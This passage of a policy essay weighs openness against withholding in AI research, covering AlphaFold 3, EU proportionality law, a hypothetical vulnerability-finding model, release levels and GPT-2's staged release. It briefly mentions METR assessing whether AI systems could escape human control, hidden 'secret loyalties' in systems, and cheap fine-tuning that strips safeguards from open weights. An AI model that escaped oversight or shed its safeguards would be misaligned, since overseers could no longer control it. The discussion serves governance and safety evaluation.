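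DeepMind defended the decision by saying that a web server balanced access for researchers against commercial interests, according to a *Nature* news report quoted in HumanProgress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using the model to look for drugs. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, recounts a *Nature* editorial, which argued that publishing peer-reviewed work from private companies spreads knowledge and that the journal's editors may decide whether authors must release all their code. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to suggest that biosecurity was a reason, but DeepMind never explicitly said so, according to an article in Undark.

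DeepMind soon promised that academics would be able to download the model within six months. A fixed deadline fits a commercial head start better than a biosecurity danger, which would not normally end by a set date. The company may also have wanted time to assess the risks, however. DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use on 11 November 2024. Academics could get the weights by filling in a form and waiting two or three days for approval, according to *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (Goddard, 2024). University scientists could then check the model and build on it, but drug companies still could not use it.

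Other groups had begun to build their own versions. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced Boltz-1, which Smith and colleagues describe as state of the art in performance and fully open source, including its training data. In October 2025 a consortium released OpenFold3, which Science News covered in *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*.

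Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that when a company withholds code, either its article contains enough detail for others to rebuild the system, and the company gains only a little time, or it does not, and the article has little scientific value. The rebuilt models suggest that AlphaFold 3 belongs in the first group, but the time gained still had value to a company looking for drugs. Meanwhile, other scientists spent months rebuilding something that already existed. Even a successful rebuild does not fully check the original article, because it can show that the method works without showing that DeepMind's reported figures were correct.

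### What researchers share now

Both disputes are over, since Google supplied the missing settings and DeepMind released its code. But many AI researchers still publish without code. Hicsonmez and colleagues used a language model to search for working code in papers from five leading conferences on machine learning and computer vision. In 2025, between 41% and 51% of accepted papers had some code available, depending on the conference, and between 16% and 26% had model weights. The true figures are probably slightly lower, because the method tends to overcount.

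One paper reports that code sharing fell at all five conferences in 2025, but its own counts show a slight rise at the International Conference on Machine Learning, from 43.7% to 44.5%. The share dropped from 48% to 41% at one conference that meets every two years, and by about two points or less at the other three. It would be fairer to say that code sharing stalled. Most of these conferences encourage authors to submit code but do not require reviewers to look at it.

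Medical researchers share less. Lee and colleagues examined 113 deep-learning studies published in five radiology journals in 2022 and found a usable model for 13 and training code for 25. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (2026) reports that fewer than 20% of the health AI articles in PubMed, a database of medical research, linked to code. Papers based on electronic health records shared code least often, so a sepsis team that published its code would be unusual in its field.

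Recent cancer studies give much the same reasons as Google did in 2020, sometimes more bluntly. *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) withholds its code and weights "to protect the potential commercial viability of our system". The code for *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) is proprietary, but academics may apply for the model and parts of the code, case by case. Given the record of data offered "on request", it would be unwise to count this as access until someone has obtained the model or code.

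*Beyond Size and Growth* (2025), on lung cancer screening, comes closer to what Google's critics wanted. It withholds the model's code but publishes the model's predictions and the software that evaluates them, so outsiders can recompute the results but cannot try the model on other patients. It gives internal tooling as a reason for withholding the code, as Google did, along with patent applications, although the researchers had already filed these and so had less need for secrecy.

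### The case for more openness in 2026

In August 2026 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, presented a framework that grew out of a 2024 meeting of more than 40 researchers, developers and policy experts. *A New Approach to Open Source AI* treats openness as a gradient and assesses each component separately, since a developer may release weights but keep the training data closed. It treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its safeguards and the setting in which people use it, not of the weights alone. The framework deliberately does not recommend one correct level of openness, so it is useful for describing a release and exposing open-washing, but less useful for deciding whether a restriction is justified. The European principle at least makes openness the default and requires anyone who departs from it to justify doing so.

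In July, the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, made a far more radical proposal. Its *Plan A* calls on the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly, on the basis of "total research transparency". Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR explains the idea in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). Roughly, anyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run any experiment a researcher can run. If one country disliked what it saw, the two would discuss it and might agree on a ban. Model weights, customer data and a little other sensitive information would stay inaccessible, even to the researchers.

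This is almost the reverse of an open-weight release, in which anyone can download the model but may learn little about how the developer made it. It would help outside safety research most. Cotra had recently helped METR assess the risk that AI systems inside four leading companies could escape human control. METR had to tie every question to that risk in advance, so it could ask about dangers it already suspected but could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. The companies could redact their answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss everything the companies had sent. Once METR could talk to more people, they raised considerations it had missed.

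Full transparency would avoid this, in Cotra's view, and would also make rules much easier to enforce. Researchers at rival companies, who have the expertise and the motive, could report violations as they happened. Companies would also find it much harder to build secret loyalties to themselves into systems that governments depend on. But she calls the proposal "a very tall order". Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. She thinks a more limited system built on outside auditors is likely, but insists that anything less than full transparency makes it harder to know whether AI systems deserve trust.

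Cotra's account of METR's work is good evidence that narrow access hides problems nobody thought to ask about. It is weaker evidence that everyone needs access, since an auditor free to ask open questions and consult outside experts might find many of the same problems. Even *Plan A* would need someone to decide which information is sensitive enough to protect, so it would reduce what is kept "as closed as necessary" but not eliminate it.

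Some people who have long worked for open science have become more cautious. Casey Greene, a co-author of the 2020 critique of Google, objects to putting openness before science and says, "rigorous is the goal and open is how we get there". Carly, an open-science adviser who blogs under her first name, quotes this with approval in *Revisiting Open Science in the Age of AI* (2026) and admits she was once "a bit fanatical". On this view, little would be lost if the sepsis team kept its records closed, provided outsiders had another reliable way to test its results. That would not satisfy someone who values openness because it gives poorer hospitals a tool or keeps companies from controlling the tool. Participants in the workshop that Smith and colleagues ran disagreed about whether openness is an end in itself or a means.

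Carly also worries that AI systems will collect and recombine open data faster than the scientists who produced the data can publish their own analyses. That is a reason to let researchers delay release until they have had a fair chance to publish, but not to keep the data closed after that.

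## When withholding is necessary

The EU has never defined "necessary". Its rules list reasons for keeping data closed but give no test for whether a reason justifies a particular restriction. For example, privacy is a good reason to keep hospital records off a public website, but not to withhold the number of records.

EU courts have worked out what "necessary" means in two related areas, the limitation of rights and public access to official documents. Neither area of law covers when a grant holder may withhold a model or dataset under the openness rule, so both apply here only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close because UNESCO's *Recommendation on Open Science* (2021) calls for restrictions to be proportionate, which is the concept EU courts use.

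### The proportionality test

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), gave the classic version of the test in a case about an EU ban on certain livestock hormones. It comes to four questions:

1. Does the restriction have a legitimate aim?
2. Does it serve that aim?
3. Would a less restrictive measure do the job?
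4. Is the benefit worth the loss?

Suppose the sepsis team withholds its code to protect patients. The aim is legitimate, but if the code contains no patient data, withholding it does not protect them, and the restriction fails on the second question. Withholding the patient records does protect patients, but if approved researchers could work with the records on a hospital server, withholding them entirely fails on the third question.

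The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2019), which advises EU lawmakers on privacy, treats necessity and proportionality as separate tests and applies necessity first. Read literally, the slogan "as closed as necessary" includes only the necessity test, so it would allow a team to withhold a valuable dataset if that were the only way to prevent a trivial harm. The fourth question rules this out, so it belongs in the test even though the slogan omits it.

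Courts do not always apply the test strictly. According to *Proportionality in EU Law* (2017), they usually ask only whether an EU measure is manifestly disproportionate, but they require member states to use the least restrictive means. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* reports that the British judge Lord Reed was similarly cautious about the "least onerous" requirement in the hormones case. The stricter version seems better suited to research. Judges presumably give EU lawmakers more room because lawmakers have to make political choices, and that reason does not apply to a research team deciding what to do with its own model.

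The test can also count against openness. EU law once required member states to let anyone look up who really owns a company, but the Court of Justice struck this down in 2022, as eucrim's *CJEU No Unrestricted Access to Data of Beneficial Owners* explains. An earlier rule had given access to people and organisations that could show a "legitimate interest", and the Court did not accept that the difficulty of defining such an interest justified opening the register to everyone. When data describe identifiable people, publishing them restricts those people's rights, so whoever wants to publish must show that it is necessary. This applies to the sepsis team's records but not to its code.

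### Foreseeable harm

The proportionality test does not settle how much evidence of harm a team needs. A useful standard comes from Regulation 1049/2001, which gives the public a right to see EU institutions' documents, with exceptions.

In 2002 Maurizio Turco asked the Council of the European Union for its lawyers' opinion on a proposed law about the reception of asylum seekers. The Council released only the introductory paragraph. It argued that publishing such advice could make people doubt whether the law was valid, and later added that disclosure would compromise its lawyers' independence. A lower court agreed, but the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the refusal in *Sweden and Turco v. Council of the European Union* (2008). It held that the risk of harm must be "reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical", and that the institution must explain how access could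 "specifically and effectively" undermine the interest it wants to protect. The Council had offered "mere assertions" about legal advice in general. The Court also thought secrecy was more likely than open debate to cause doubts about the law.

The Court allowed institutions to start from a presumption about a category of documents rather than make a new argument for each one, as long as they check that the presumption holds for the document in question. An institution may also withhold an especially sensitive opinion if it gives detailed reasons. Similarly, a laboratory could presume that it should not release models that find security flaws, but it would have to check that a particular model finds flaws an attacker could use.

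Judges still decide such cases both ways. In March 2026, the General Court ruled on a partial refusal to release documents about two pesticides in *ClientEarth AISBL v European Commission* (2026). *EU Commission loses another court case over pesticide doc access* (Eccles and Brzeziński, 2026) reports that the court found the Commission should have granted access. That same month, *Technical Vaccine Data Does Not Have To Be Disclosed On Request* (Bollen, 2026) reported a judgment that allowed the European Medicines Agency to withhold technical data on a COVID-19 vaccine from the public.

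The regulation binds EU institutions and agencies, not grant holders, so nobody can use it to demand a university's model weights. It does cover documents about a project that the funder holds. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, used it to ask REA for documents on iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that tested technology meant to detect travellers' lies from their facial expressions. In 2021 the General Court found that REA had wrongly refused part of the request. Breyer appealed for fuller access and lost in 2023. De Bandt's *Breyer Case* explains that the Court of Justice accepted that public funding can create a genuine public interest in disclosure, but not that this interest must outweigh the participants' commercial interests. ARTICLE 19's *EU: Court denies full transparency about emotion recognition* objects that the 2021 judgment seemed to postpone democratic oversight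 until such projects had ended.

The analogy with research is imperfect in an important way, because a research team can't control the people who might misuse its model the way the Council could deal with improper pressure on its lawyers. The Court could therefore tell the Council to address that pressure rather than hide the lawyers' advice.

### Six premises

Imagine another team, also invented, that has trained a model to find flaws in the software that runs water-treatment plants. Plant operators could use the model to repair their systems, and attackers could use it to break in. The team wants to withhold the weights. Put together, the two legal standards suggest that its justification needs six premises:

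1. Releasing the weights would enable a specified harm.
2. People could not already cause that harm by other means.
3. Withholding the weights would reduce the harm.
4. No milder restriction would do.
5. The loss to science is smaller than the harm avoided.
6. The restriction will end when the reason for it does.

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing "concerns about malicious applications". Some researchers supported the decision, while others called it futile or a publicity stunt. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, argue that people on the two sides of such disputes often disagree about how large the risks are, whether restricting release reduces them, and whether much more dangerous systems will arrive soon. The last question matters mainly for deciding whether to set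 up procedures for later models, and expecting such systems soon would not make it necessary to withhold a harmless model today.

### Specifying the harm

The water team should be able to say who would do what with the weights. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) describe a path from research to harm in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*. Malicious people have to learn of a capability, believe it would help them, and have the skill and resources to use it. The results then have to be good enough for them to continue. In the water team's case, these people might be a criminal group that knows how to extort money from companies but lacks the expertise to find flaws in control software, and could run a downloaded model to find them.

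Requiring a team to specify the harm before it withholds anything favours dangers that are easy to imagine. The worst outcomes may come about in ways nobody has identified, and Ovadya and Whittlestone themselves warn that indirect harms are harder to foresee and may matter more in the long run. But the team still has to identify at least one way that harm could occur, because otherwise it cannot tell which component to withhold, or whether withholding anything would help.

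It is harder to say how probable the harm must be. *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, a voluntary statement that grew out of public consultations at the Université de Montréal in 2017 and 2018, sets a high threshold. Under its principle of prudence, restricting access to an algorithm is prudent when misuse would endanger public health or safety "and has a high probability of occurrence". People who take a precautionary view reply that probability cannot be the only test. Hardly anyone would ignore a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of an attack that could poison a city's water, even though that probability is not high.

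The precautionary view is right about this, and the Declaration can partly accommodate it. The Declaration calls restriction prudent above the threshold without calling it imprudent below. It also says public authorities should open the code of their decision-making algorithms except where there is "a high risk of serious danger if misused", and "risk" can cover severity as well as probability. But it also says, with no exception, that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all", which creates the tension that Whittlestone and Ovadya's title refers to.

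Precaution has the opposite problem. If any conceivable catastrophe is enough, however unlikely, a team could justify withholding almost anything. The standard from the Turco case limits this, because "foreseeable" is best read as requiring good grounds for thinking a harm could happen, rather than a high probability that it will. The water team may have excellent grounds, such as tests in which the model found exploitable flaws, even if the harm will probably never happen.

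### Harm that is already available

Withholding a model hinders research somewhat and protects very little if attackers can already download a similar one. The relevant risk is therefore the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it (the section on dual-use research covers the evidence).

Capabilities described as "already available" can differ greatly in how much effort they take to use. Ovadya and Whittlestone give the example of synthetic faces. Experts had been able to generate fairly convincing ones for well over a year before websites let anyone do so with a click. After that, people without expertise could create fake accounts without using photographs of real people, which investigators could trace with an image search. The water team should therefore ask whether the same people could already cause the same harm with about the same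 effort.

Ovadya and Whittlestone raise a more difficult objection, which they call the composition problem. Two pieces of research that each seem harmless can be dangerous together. One group might publish a method for mapping a plant's network and another a model that finds flaws, and each could truthfully argue that its own release adds little. The water team can partly address this by checking whether its release would be dangerous in combination with anything already public, but it can't check against work nobody has published yet. Some harmful combinations will therefore pass the test, which is a weakness of judging releases one at a time.

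### Security by obscurity

Computer security specialists have long distrusted "security by obscurity", the idea that hiding how a system works keeps it safe. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply this lesson to AI. They concede that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's work harder, but secrecy becomes a problem when the system's owners rely on it as their main defence. Flaws exist whether or not anyone publishes them, and secrecy keeps away outsiders who might have found them before attackers did and helped to fix them.

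This is a strong argument against withholding the flaws the water team's model has found, and against a company hiding how its safety filter works in the hope that nobody will get around it. For the flaws, the security profession has a better practice called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the people who can fix the flaw, gives them time, and then publishes.

Kerckhoffs's argument is weaker against withholding the weights. He was writing about systems that protect information, whereas a model is closer to a tool for attack. Studying a defence helps its designers improve it, but copies of an attack tool help attackers at least until people have changed their defences. Even cryptographers keep the key secret, and they can replace it if it leaks, but nobody can replace weights that strangers have already downloaded. Ovadya and Whittlestone also note a claim that obscurity remains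 crucial in fighting spam, where senders adapt to any filter they can inspect.

Even an effective secret may not last, because other groups can repeat the work. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the defector problem, in which some researchers agree to hold back and others ignore the agreement and gain an advantage. How long secrecy lasts presumably depends on how many groups have the skill and computing power, how much the published article reveals, and how much it helps to know that the result is possible. Other groups needed only months to rebuild AlphaFold 3 after *Nature* published a detailed description of it. By contrast, the researchers behind Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in a video, never shared their code, and three years later there was still no easy-to-use product based on the technique. Ovadya and Whittlestone think the lack of a product made misuse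 much less likely, but they do not attribute that lack to secrecy, so the case is weak evidence that withholding code works.

Withholding a model can be worthwhile even if it only works for a short time. If a rival will release an equivalent of the water model in 18 months, withholding it prevents harm for only that long, but it also deprives science of the model for only that long, so the balance between the two may not change much. How people use the time matters more. If plant operators run the model privately and fix the problems it finds, the rival's release will do less damage. If they do nothing, withholding the model only delays the harm.

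### Milder restrictions

Teams have many options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Ovadya and Whittlestone sort them by content, timing and audience. The water team could release a weaker model, give operators a year's head start, or let approved researchers send queries to a server without downloading the weights.

None of these measures protects as well as complete secrecy. Approved users can leak or abuse what they receive, and screening them is difficult. When Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote, researchers often vetted applicants by "error-prone ad-hoc Googling". This creates a problem for the legal test, because lawyers commonly count a milder measure as an alternative only if it works equally well. Hardly anything is as safe as full closure, so full closure would pass nearly every time.

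If controlled access would remove most of the risk, the team has to ask whether removing the rest by withholding entirely justifies losing all the work approved researchers would have done. The difficulty of defining who deserves access alone is a poor reason to skip this comparison. In the company-register case, the Court did not accept that this difficulty justified giving everyone access, and by the same reasoning it should not justify denying access to everyone.

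### The loss to science

The team now has to weigh a possible attack on a water supply against the research that withholding the model would prevent, and the two have no common unit. It also has a conflict of interest, since it bears little of the loss and may profit from keeping the model to itself. Whittlestone and Ovadya want established processes for such decisions, partly so that laboratories cannot use the risk of misuse as an excuse to hoard their advances. They also count the concentration of power in a few wealthy groups and countries as a risk of restriction. That risk is easy to leave out of the comparison because it does not show up in any single project.

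A team that releases or withholds a model implicitly weighs the harm of release against the loss from withholding, even if it never does so explicitly. The comparison may be subjective, but the team can at least write down who would have used the model and for what. In the Turco case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that openness itself can be a public interest that outweighs a harm. By analogy, outsiders should not have to identify a specific study that secrecy prevented for the loss to count.

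### When the restriction ends

Under Regulation 1049/2001, an exception lasts only as long as the document's content justifies it, and generally no more than 30 years. If an exception covers only part of a document, the institution must release the rest. A research team could adopt both rules, and the first would stop it from withholding material after the reason for doing so has passed.

A fixed end date is risky, however, if the danger has no natural end. Ovadya and Whittlestone compare growing access to a technology to a ratchet, because people can rarely undo it. A team that promised to release its weights in 2028 might have to choose between breaking its promise and making an irreversible release. Fixing a date for review instead avoids this. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggest reassessing the risk at set intervals, perhaps every two months, or tying release to an event, such as another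 group publishing the same technology. The water team could wait until most operators have repaired the flaws its model can find. The UNESCO *Recommendation on Open Science* recognises that the need for restrictions can change in either direction, so a review might also lead a team to close something that was open, if that is still possible.

### A numerical example

An example with invented numbers shows how the premises combine. Suppose a successful attack would do 1,000 units of harm, and releasing the water model openly would yield 3 units of benefit a year. Controlled access would yield 2 units a year and remove 80% of the risk that open release would add. Full closure would yield no benefit and add no risk.

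Let *p* be the amount by which open release raises the yearly chance of an attack. The expected value of each option, per year, is then:

- open release: 3 − 1,000*p*
- controlled access: 2 − 200*p*
- full closure: 0

Controlled access is better than open release when 2 − 200*p* is greater than 3 − 1,000*p*, or when *p* is above 0.00125 (0.125 percentage points). Closure is better than controlled access when 2 − 200*p* is below zero, or when *p* is above 0.01 (1 percentage point).

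| Added yearly chance of harm | Open release | Controlled access | Full closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 0.125 points | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 points | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 point | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 points | −17 | −2 | 0 |

There is a practical reason to ask about milder restrictions. A team choosing only between open release and closure would close the model once the added risk passed 0.3 points, but controlled access is better than either when the added risk is between 0.3 points and 1 point.

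The result depends on how much of the added risk controlled access removes. If it removed only 40%, it would be the best option only between 0.25 and about 0.33 points. If it removed a third or less, it would never be the best option, because it gives up a third of the benefit. A team that proposes controlled access should therefore have some evidence that its screening works.

These thresholds are all far below a "high probability". If the team withheld a model only when harm was highly probable, as a strict reading of the Montréal Declaration would suggest, it might release one that added 5 points to the yearly risk, at an expected loss of 47 units a year. If the harm were 100 times greater, both thresholds would be 100 times lower.

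### When the probability is uncertain

The team will not know *p*. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that open release adds 0.05 points of risk and a 10% chance that it adds 2 points. The probability-weighted average is 0.245 points. At that level, controlled access is worth about 1.5 units a year and open release only about 0.55. If the team acted on the more likely figure alone, it would release the model.

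With these two possible values, controlled access is better than open release once the team thinks the higher value is about 4% likely, and closure is better than controlled access only once that probability reaches about 49%. A modest but well-founded suspicion that the model is dangerous is therefore enough to justify screening users, but not to justify shutting everyone out.

A strictly precautionary team might instead choose the option with the best worst case. It would pick closure, because controlled access loses 2 units a year if the higher figure is true. It would do so even if that figure had a one-in-a-million chance of being true, which is why the grounds for a suspicion matter so much. Averaging also has weaknesses, because it treats a small chance of disaster as equivalent to a moderate loss and leaves out the possibility that people who drink the water gain nothing from the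 research.

Uncertainty also makes it valuable to wait, if the team can learn something in the meantime. Suppose a year of controlled access would show which figure is correct. The team could then release the model if the risk was low and withdraw it if the risk was high. This would yield an average of 2.25 units a year from then on, compared with about 1.5 if the team kept controlled access without learning anything. The team can keep the option to withdraw the model only if approved users work through a server. It could not withdraw an openly released model if the risk turned out to be 2 points.

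## Parts of an AI project and the ways to share each

The water team can cut off access to a model on its own server, but it cannot withdraw an article once people have read it. Because of such differences, a team has to ask whether withholding is necessary for each part of a project separately. An AI developer can open some parts of a system and keep others closed. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Unbundling AI Openness* that people instead place the whole system on one scale from closed to open because they are used to ordinary software, where openness depended on who could see the source code.

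### What each part lets others do

| Part | What others can check | What they can build | How someone could misuse it | Remedy if release was a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Whether it fits other evidence | Research that starts from the result | Learn that something harmful is possible | Correct it if false; nobody can unlearn it if true |
| Method | Whether the design supports the claim | A similar model, given data and computing power | Rebuild a harmful model | None once people have read it |
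| Training code | Errors and steps the article left out | The same kind of model from other data | Rebuild a harmful model with less skill | Publish a corrected version; old copies remain |
| Training data | Errors, bias and overlap with the test | New models | Identify people in the data | Take the file down; copies remain |
| Weights | How the model performs on new cases | Adapted versions, without the cost of training | Run the model unmonitored, with its safeguards removed | None once strangers have downloaded them |
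| Evaluation results | Whether the scores follow from the outputs | Comparisons between models | Pick the best model for a harmful task | Correct errors |
| Prompts and test items | Whether the test measures what it should | The same test for other models | Train a model on the answers | Write new items |

Weights are the hardest part to release safely. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models have "no undo button", because anyone can copy the file and pass it on. People can also cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new data), and well-meaning users sometimes weaken them this way without noticing. A licence can forbid misuse but is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite an allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite the licence's ban on such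 use.

Weights that anyone can download may still be too expensive for many people to use. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculated that running Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the best open-weight models, took at least eight specialised processors costing about $200,000, plus servers. Releasing a very large model may therefore help a well-funded attacker more than a small university. The sepsis model would presumably run on an ordinary computer, so hardware costs would not exclude poorer hospitals, but they would not protect patients from attackers either.

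*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) sorts 17 parts of a project into three classes, each of which includes the one below it. An "open model" comes with its weights, design, evaluation results and documentation, so others can use and adapt it but cannot confirm everything its developer claims. "Open tooling" adds the code and the evaluation data, and "open science" adds the training data. The sepsis team could not get past the lowest class, because its evaluation data are patient records too. It might not even reach that class, because developers must publish in full any benchmark (a standard test) they made, and the patient records the team set aside for testing arguably count as one. The framework measures only how complete a release is, not whether there were good reasons to leave something out, so a low class is no evidence that a team withheld more than necessary.

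The framework also treats weights as data and recommends licensing them as such. It has no legal force, but if the European Commission took the same view, Horizon Europe's open-data requirement would presumably cover weights.

### How the parts depend on each other

Withholding one part of a project achieves little if another part reveals the same information. The more detail an article gives about its method, the less a team protects by withholding the code, as with AlphaFold 3. Releasing the code may still save an unskilled attacker some work, but it helps a skilled one little and lets honest readers find mistakes.

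Weights can reveal some of the data used to train a model, because the model may memorise individual records during training (the next section explains how). If the sepsis team withheld its records but published the weights without testing for memorisation, it might still release some of those records.

Publishing test items can spoil the test, because developers train language models on web text and a model that has seen the questions and answers can score well by recalling them. But readers who cannot see the items cannot judge the test's quality. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, is more flexible about this than *The Model Openness Framework*. Under this format, developers who cannot publish everything would state what they offer instead, such as a representative sample or controlled access, and what limits remain. A sensible compromise is to publish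 some items, keep the rest for future tests, and have an outsider confirm that the hidden items resemble the published ones.

### Forms of access between open and closed

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the ways to release an AI system in six levels:

1. fully closed
2. gradual or staged release
3. hosted access, usually through a website
4. access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send queries to the model
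5. downloadable weights
6. fully open, with every part available

Outsiders can study a system more easily towards the open end of the gradient, but its developer has less control over misuse. The gradient is useful for comparing whole systems, but staged release does not quite belong on it because it is a schedule, whereas the other levels describe what people can get at a given moment. Hosted and API access also apply only to the model, so a team needs other options for its data.

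An embargo keeps part of a project closed until a set date. It suits temporary reasons for withholding, such as a pending patent application, but someone has to remember the date after the project's staff have moved on.

In a staged release, a developer starts with weaker versions or a small group of users and watches for harm before releasing more. This works only if the early stages give some idea of what the later ones will do, and if nobody leaks what is still being withheld. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to Solaiman. The developer also chooses who gets early access, so testers may worry about losing it if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose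 the testers instead.

Registration requires people to identify themselves and accept terms before they download a file. This may deter casual misuse, but people can lie on the form or pass the file on.

Under controlled access, someone checks who each applicant is and what they plan to do, and approved applicants sign an agreement. This takes time, and each additional user could leak the material. OpenAI negotiated separately with each organisation that tested GPT-2. It later suggested vetting people once for several models, much as some genetics researchers do when they share data.

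A developer can also keep the weights on its own server and let people use the model through an interface. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits this idea, known as structured access, to the researcher Toby Shevlane and says it lets the developer enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. But the developer can also change or retire the model, and then nobody can repeat an earlier test. The interface also doesn't hide everything about the model. Solaiman reports that outsiders used OpenAI's API to work out the sizes of its GPT-3 models. Medical models pose a further problem because other hospitals would have to send their patients' records to the developer's server.

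In a secure environment, researchers analyse data on a server that the data holder controls, and staff check that the results researchers take away do not identify anyone. The checks cost money and slow the work down. A related technology, the secure enclave, isolates a computation so that a tester can examine a model without seeing its weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once, and that such tools probably need to become more efficient before people can rely on them at scale.

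Finally, an outside evaluator can inspect what the public cannot see. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths of access. With black-box access, evaluators can only send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access shows them all of the internal workings and lets them fine-tune the model. Evaluators with deeper access are less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but they also need time. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means. Even a thorough inspection gives the public only a conclusion, so people have to trust the evaluator's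 competence and independence.

### GPT-2 and staged release

GPT-2 is the classic example of staged release. The model predicted the next word of a text and could continue a prompt for several paragraphs. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would publish a technical paper and a small version of the model but withhold the full model, the training code and the dataset. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse and spam.

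*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the sizes of the four versions. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November, the same day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

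OpenAI used the nine months to study the risks with four outside partners. Researchers at Cornell University had people rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two scores made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text. It considered the detector too unreliable to use alone but published it, acknowledging that this could help people evade it.

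In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This was weak evidence that the full model was safe, since the public had only had smaller versions, and OpenAI admitted that it might not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. While monitoring online forums, it had found some people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but they seemed to lack the skills. These discussions had declined by mid-May. OpenAI attributed them to media attention after its February announcement, so its warning about misuse may have attracted some of these people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had objected in February that hinting at dangers without backing them up carries its own risks, whether or not OpenAI was right to withhold the model.

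By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Another group published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded in their GPT-2 report that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because OpenAI had already described the model and released a smaller one. They expected staged release to mainly affect people with limited or moderate skills and resources.

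Nobody knows whether the delay prevented any harm. It led to useful research, but partners with controlled access to the larger versions did much of that work, and OpenAI could have arranged their access without releasing the smaller versions in stages. The report recommended better ways to weigh the risks and benefits of publication, easier sharing of models with outside testers, and more contact between laboratories about unpublished work.

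Solaiman's survey of systems announced from 2018 to 2022 found that large companies increasingly withheld their most powerful models or offered them only through an interface, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Open weights have since become common again. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists major releases from Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 to GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, in August 2026. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, but its main GPT models, like Anthropic's Claude, are still available only through an interface. Far fewer developers publish their training data and code along with the weights. Some developers now limit models with strong hacking abilities to selected users (see the section on dual-use research).

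### What researchers thought in 2019

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that asked machine-learning researchers which parts of their work they should share. The survey went to 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least some of the questions. They responded in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2. Each respondent rated three of seven parts from 0 to 5. A 3 meant that researchers "are encouraged to share" the part, a 4 meant that they need a very strong reason not to, and a 5 meant that they must share it every time.

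| Part | Mean score |
|---|---|
| High-level description of the method | 4.81 |
| Results | 4.63 |
| Detailed description of the method | 4.52 |
| Algorithms | 4.30 |
| Code | 3.74 |
| Training data | 3.54 |
| Trained model | 3.46 |

Eighty-four percent of respondents said that researchers must always share the high-level description, compared with 22% for the trained model. Views on the model varied by where respondents took their first degree, with a mean score of 4.04 for Asia and 3.16 for North America. Most (59%) also wanted institutions to discuss the ethics of publishing potentially harmful work before it came out.

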